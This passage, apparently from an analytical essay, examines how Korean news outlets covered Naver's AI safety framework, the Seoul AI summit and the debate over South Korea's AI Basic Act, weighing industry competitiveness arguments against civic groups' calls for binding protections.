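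Korean outlets returned to Naver's framework mostly when Naver had something to announce. In June 2024, The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* clearly described the two risks and the quarterly checks. But it softened the strictest instruction, reporting that Naver would delay risky systems until it had made them safe. The framework treats most cases that way, but in one it says "do not deploy". The article also did not mention that Naver had promised such a document in Seoul less than four weeks earlier. That December, the newspaper covered Naver again in *Naver Shares AI Safety Policy Cases at the UN*.

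Korean reporters had an easy opportunity for a more critical article in February 2025, when The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog, announced that ten of the 16 original signatories had failed to publicly meet every part of the commitments and that no company had earned more than a B-minus. It singled out Meta, xAI and Mistral AI in its press release. Its online tracker covered all 16 companies, so a reporter in Seoul could have looked up Samsung and Naver.

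The second version of Naver's framework got a similar reception to the first. In *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, Lee So-hyun (2026) of the business daily Edaily wrote that Naver was widening its safety management from models to services. She quoted only Naver's head of AI safety policy and did not report that the new version had dropped loss of control. She also wrote that Naver had unveiled the original framework at the Seoul summit, as did ZDNet Korea's *이용자 보호로 개념 확장…네이버, 'AI 안전성 체계 2.0' 공개* (2026). Naver only announced the plan there and did not publish the framework until June. The two articles made this mistake on the same day, so both reporters were probably working from the same company announcement.

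In September 2026 Naver released its first progress report under the new system, which the news agency Newspim covered in *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개* (2026). Edaily's *네이버, AI 안전도 서비스별로 관리한다…110개 위험 쪼개고 1만건 검증* (2026) cited 110 risks and 10,000 checks in its headline, but neither number shows how much risk Naver would accept.

The business site Newsway took up a better question on 5 October 2026. In a headline contrasting companies' "self-checks" with outside verification, it asked how Naver and Kakao were responding. It reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were bringing in external evaluation and that the two Korean companies were broadening their safety management in the same direction. Kakao had never signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Samsung had, but the article compared only Naver and Kakao.

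## Safety and industrial competitiveness in Korean coverage

During the week of the Seoul summit, South Korea had voluntary promises from its companies but no general AI law. A bill for one, the AI Basic Act, had been in the National Assembly since December 2022. It lapsed on 29 May 2024, when the Assembly's term ended, a week after the ministers met. Korean articles that weighed AI safety against the competitiveness of Korean industry were usually written with this bill in mind. Some people quoted in them thought safety rules would help Korean firms sell abroad, and others feared the rules would slow them down. Civic groups wanted binding protection for citizens and rejected industry's worries as a reason to go without it.

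### Rules as a way into foreign markets

In April 2024 The Asia Business Daily ran a series called "AI Safety Crisis", but one article in it, *Korea, If Delayed Further, Global Entry Will Be Difficult*, is mostly about exports. The article's main source was Kim Myung-joo, who headed an AI ethics association and a research centre at Seoul Women's University. Kim said that Korean AI companies had grown up in a "regulatory blind spot" while the EU and the US were setting rules, and that they might have to rebuild their technology to enter Europe or be shut out. He said common norms at home would let them build to the right standard from the start. He suggested following the EU's AI Act, which he said also contained measures to promote industry, by passing a fairly abstract law first and adding the details later through regulations.

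Prime Minister Han Duck-soo made a similar point at the AI Global Forum on 22 May. The Korea Times quoted him as calling safety "a crucial factor determining sustainability in the global market". The Asia Business Daily also quoted the remark, but neither paper reported a supporting reason or example.

The best reply is that a company selling in Europe must obey European law whether or not Korea has its own law. A Korean law saves that company work only if the two sets of rules match closely or European regulators accept Korean checks. Otherwise the company must follow both sets, and firms that sell only in Korea pay to comply without gaining any export benefit. The competitiveness argument also depends on foreign rules staying strict, and it is no reason to protect people whose treatment doesn't affect exports, such as Korean workers whose employers monitor them with AI.

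### Regulation as a brake on industry

The same article quoted the head of an AI startup, who asked not to be named. He said companies still had to prove the economic value of AI to justify the money invested, and that regulation could damage a market that was not yet established. He wanted the government to allow new products first and regulate later, with companies inspecting themselves in the meantime. But he also wanted a law, because selling AI needed a legal and administrative basis.

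Andrew Ng made a more precise case in his keynote at the forum. "Governments should regulate applications, not the technology itself," The Asia Business Daily quoted him as saying. His examples were chatbots, medical devices, social media feeds and political deepfakes. The same model could be behind all four, but the harm they can do varies widely. A regulator can demand trials for a medical device without burdening the developer of a harmless chatbot. Ng's rule would allow strict laws on deepfakes, for instance, so it does not really support the startup head's wish to regulate later.

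Some dangers come from the model itself, which is a problem for Ng's approach of regulating applications. A model that can help a terrorist obtain a biological weapon, one of the risks ministers singled out in Seoul that day, is dangerous before anyone has built a product with it, and a terrorist would not seek a regulator's approval. The Asia Business Daily introduced Ng as another speaker who "emphasized AI safety" and did not mention that his approach would give governments little power over the dangers the ministers had just described.

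### The six civic groups

The joint statement of 20 May came from six organisations: People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD), the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, the Institute for Digital Rights, the digital information committee of the lawyers' association Minbyun, a committee of the group Cultural Action, and a campaign for free healthcare. Minbyun sent it to news organisations in Korean and English.

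The groups welcomed the Bletchley meeting, the G7's work and a UN resolution of March 2024, and hoped that Seoul would help turn abstract principles into concrete and effective rules. But they complained that the summit had promised inclusion and left them out. They wrote that civil society organisations critical of the government's AI policies had not been invited, and that the official website did not properly explain how the summit would run or who the "relevant stakeholder groups" were. They argued that the public would find it hard to trust the resulting rules if the process was not open.

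The groups also disagreed with the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, about what inclusion meant. Lee had promised to share the benefits of AI and respect cultural and linguistic diversity. The groups wanted developing countries and marginalised people to help govern AI, in a forum where all countries could take part equally, instead of an "elite club of a few developed countries". The Korean version says the organisers damaged the value of inclusion from the start, while the slightly milder English version says the way the summit was run "inadvertently" undermined it.

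The British government's list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), is consistent with the complaint about invitations. It includes foreign organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Future of Life Institute, but the only Korean names under academia and civil society are two universities, KAIST and Seoul National University. The Asia Business Daily correctly reported that civil society had taken part in the ministers' session, but readers could easily have assumed that this included Korean groups.

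The AI Global Forum held a session on digital rights the same day. The Asia Business Daily's *Global AI Experts Unite* lists as speakers a university president, a Korean vice-minister, a Polish official, the head of Korea's software industry association, and employees of Amazon Web Services and Naver, but no one from a civic group. Cho Jun-hee, the association's head, called for flexible laws and for consultative bodies of "diverse stakeholders" to balance innovation and safety.

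The statement's sharpest criticism concerns the AI Basic Act. The science ministry had said that Korea needed to prevent abuses such as deepfakes, but it had defended the bill's lack of penalties by saying that "excessive regulation may stifle the development of the industry". The groups called this a contradiction. They could not see why a duty to control risks was excessive, or how the government would prevent abuse without one. They asked the next National Assembly to pass a law with real substance, and asked governments to agree on international rules so that companies could not get around national ones. They had taken the ministry's defence from an article in the Digital Times, a Korean newspaper, so its position was available to reporters before the summit.

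The groups' request for international rules is also their best answer to concerns about competitiveness. If every large market regulates AI, a Korean company loses little to its rivals by obeying. But Korea had to decide on its own law before such rules existed. Until they did, a Korean law might burden Korean companies most, because officials in Seoul can investigate Naver far more easily than a developer in California. The groups did not discuss that burden or how much of it would be acceptable.

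The Korea Herald, Korea JoongAng Daily and The Asia Business Daily did not quote the groups in their main reports on the Seoul Declaration. Korean-language outlets may well have quoted them, since Minbyun addressed the statement to the press in general. In Britain, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* drew on interviews with technology experts and civil society groups and raised questions about "who exactly is being included" and which risks took priority.

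### Why both sides could regret the delay

*Legislature still sitting on the AI Basic Act* (2024), a Korea JoongAng Daily opinion piece that Daum News carried on 8 May, opened by contrasting Nvidia, one of four companies in the world worth more than $2 trillion, with Korea, which was moving "at a snail's pace" because its politicians were fighting each other. The newspaper argued that Korean companies had too little regulation. Without guidelines on what was allowed, they could not experiment with confidence, and they risked lawsuits and trouble over deepfakes and fraud.

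The last sentence of the English version is less clear about this. It warns that "stalled lawmaking and regulations" must not hold back industry, which a reader could take as a complaint about rules. In the Korean sentence, the obstacle is a gap in legislation and regulation.

The newspaper also described the EU's AI Act as a way to protect European companies, which is at best a partial account. *Significance, Contents, and Limitations of the Korean Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (Yang, 2025) describes the European approach as an attempt to prevent harm to people's basic rights, including discrimination and the misuse of personal data such as facial images.

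When the bill lapsed, The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Dangun Law Repeal Bills Also Fail* quoted an industry insider who had much the same worry as Korea JoongAng Daily. The insider feared that a company might not survive if rules arrived late and forced it to shut down a service. Even a business that disliked regulation could therefore regret the delay, because it would rather know the rules before investing. People who wanted protection could regret it too, because there was still no AI law to enforce. Only one of the seven lawmakers who had originally proposed the bill had won a seat in the next Assembly, and the newspaper expected a new bill to take considerable time.

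But the civic groups had urged the Assembly to discard this bill and hold proper discussions in the next term, according to *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report by Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights. A subcommittee had passed the bill in February 2023 with little debate. It gave companies few responsibilities and included the principle "permit first, regulate later", which the National Human Rights Commission recommended removing that August.

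The science ministry eventually agreed to drop the principle. According to Chang and colleagues, however, it changed little else and told companies in closed meetings that it had "minimally incorporated" civil society's objections. They also write that the ministry used the Seoul summit as an excuse to press for the bill's passage. The two organisations had campaigned against the bill, and the ministry would probably dispute this account.

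The Asia Business Daily reported that civic groups had strongly opposed "permit first, regulate later", and expected the same dispute to return. The Korea Herald's editorial *Good bills abandoned* (2024), which Daum News carried on 29 May, however, listed the AI bill among measures that it called "imperative" for the country and over which it said "there was no dispute". This may have been a fair description of the two main parties, but it was wrong about the civic groups and left out the state's own human rights commission.

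### Editorials before and after the summit

Less than seven months earlier, after the Bletchley summit, the Korea Herald had written about AI quite differently. In *Strengthen AI safety* (2023), it warned of "potentially destructive threats" and wrote that Korea was only beginning to understand the dangers of frontier AI. It mentioned criticism of the government's Digital Bill of Rights, a set of principles that agencies and companies had yet to put into practice, and complained that Korea still had no specific rules against voice-deepfake scams. It wanted the stalled AI bills passed to balance innovation and safety.

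In May 2024 the same newspaper described the AI bill as "aimed at fostering the artificial intelligence industry" and listed it beside tax credits for chipmakers. The bill was only one item in an editorial about a dysfunctional parliament, so the description is weak evidence that the editors had changed their minds about AI. Still, the editorial did not mention the summit, which had ended only a week before.

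Both concerns appear in The Korea Times' March 2024 editorial *EU's AI Act*, where they are somewhat at odds. The newspaper warned of "catastrophic consequences" if regulation failed to steer AI, and wanted the government to use every available resource to regulate it. A few paragraphs later, it worried that overly strict rules would hurt Korea in the global AI race. It ended by asking for "audacious assistance to AI companies" and a cautious approach to ethical problems. It is possible to want both, but the newspaper did not say which rules would be too strict, and the dispute over the bill was largely about that question.

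None of these pieces is about the summit, and all appeared in English. They do not show where the Chosun Ilbo, the Dong-A Ilbo, the Hankyoreh or the Kyunghyang Shinmun stood.

### The law's passage and its critics

The civic groups' views got more attention in the press once parliament took up the subject again. The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024), a translation from its sister paper, the Hankook Ilbo, covered a committee hearing that September. The article cited experts who wanted a minimal law, as well as Yoo Seung-ik of PSPD, who called for effective enforcement measures. PSPD was one of the six groups behind the May statement. Reporters may have quoted it more readily in September because critics had a formal role at the hearing.

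The Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. The Act combined 19 bills, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A week before the vote, the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, praised the bill for balancing industrial development and trust at an awards ceremony hosted by The Asia Business Daily. The newspaper covered his speech in *Minister Yusangim* (2024). Yang judged that the Act mixed the European and American approaches but leaned towards promoting industry.

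The Act follows Ng's advice only partly. Many of its duties depend on how a company uses AI, but developers must also assess and reduce the risks of systems trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The civic groups won some changes, including wider labelling of AI-generated content and a right for affected people to file complaints. They were unhappy that the Act banned no uses of AI, exempted defence and national security, and allowed fines only when a company ignored an order to correct a violation. The lack of bans weakens Kim's case about exports, since a company could comply with the Korean Act and still sell a product that is illegal in Europe.

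By 2025, foreign rules had become a weaker argument for regulating AI in Korea. The US had scrapped the executive order on AI that The Asia Business Daily had held up as an example the year before, and President Donald Trump was promising to remove more regulation. Financial News, a business daily, compared regulation to "sandbags tied to our ankles" in *While the U.S. Loosens AI Regulations, South Korea Remains Shackled* (2025), and wanted the provisions of the Act it considered excessive relaxed or suspended. It complained specifically about fines and did not discuss any danger the Act was supposed to reduce.

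The editorial cited the new science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, who also favoured suspending the fines. Bae had spoken at the September 2024 hearing as head of LG AI Research, one of the companies behind the Seoul AI Business Pledge, and asked for a minimal set of standards.

Financial News' *As the 'AI Basic Act' Becomes the First in the World* (2026), published four days before the Act took effect, was more moderate. The newspaper welcomed the legal framework but reported a survey in which 98% of Korean AI startups had no practical system for complying with it. The survey shows that startups were unprepared, but not whether the law's requirements were excessive. The newspaper's more serious objection was that Korean authorities would struggle to enforce the law against foreign companies, putting only domestic firms at a disadvantage. In 2024, Kim had worried instead about Korean companies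 having to meet foreign rules abroad.

The government had by then promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines, which gave civic groups another reason to doubt that the law would protect anyone. In June 2025 MLex's *South Korea's AI policy needs more balance, civil society groups say* (2025) reported a joint statement from five organisations, including PSPD, Jinbonet and Minbyun, opposing the new government's policy of prioritising AI promotion.

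That November the business daily Hankyung reported on the dispute over the draft enforcement decree, the regulation that fills in the Act's details. Civic groups called the resulting controls "virtually non-existent", while industry said regulation would "hinder AI competitiveness". Sangeun Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, wrote that critics saw the robot patrol dogs Hyundai Steel had deployed at a plant as a tool for monitoring workers, but that the strictest duties would probably not apply to them. Hospitals using AI for diagnosis, companies using it in hiring and banks using it to assess loans would not even have to explain that use. The English version, on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, is an abridgement, so readers cannot tell from it how much space Hankyung gave each side, but the business newspaper did present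 the case for stronger protection in concrete detail.

### The San Francisco declaration

President Lee Jae Myung's *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* of 24 July 2026 is a speech by one president, whereas the similarly named Seoul Declaration is an agreement between governments. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Broadcom sat on the stage as Lee spoke. Samsung's chairman and Naver's founder, who had both addressed the leaders' session in 2024, also attended.

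Ji (2026) covered Lee's speech for The Korea Herald in *Lee's San Francisco declaration casts Korea as hub*. Lee offered Korea as a "trusted production base" for AI chips and a place where companies could put technology to use "faster than anywhere else". He also wanted AI to develop in a "more responsible and human-centered way", with benefits for small businesses and vulnerable groups. The article therefore gave a large place to innovation and inclusion, two of the three goals of the Seoul summit. It does not use the words "safety" or "risk", and the only "safeguard" it mentions is a network of semiconductor plants meant to keep factories running if supplies fail.

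Much of this emphasis was probably Lee's own, since an investment pitch is not an obvious place to discuss dangerous models. But Ji quoted only Lee, although critics of his programme were easy to find. *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, discussed the "AI Basic Society" slogan that Lee used in San Francisco and asked whether a policy built on speed and competitiveness reflected the views of citizens and workers.
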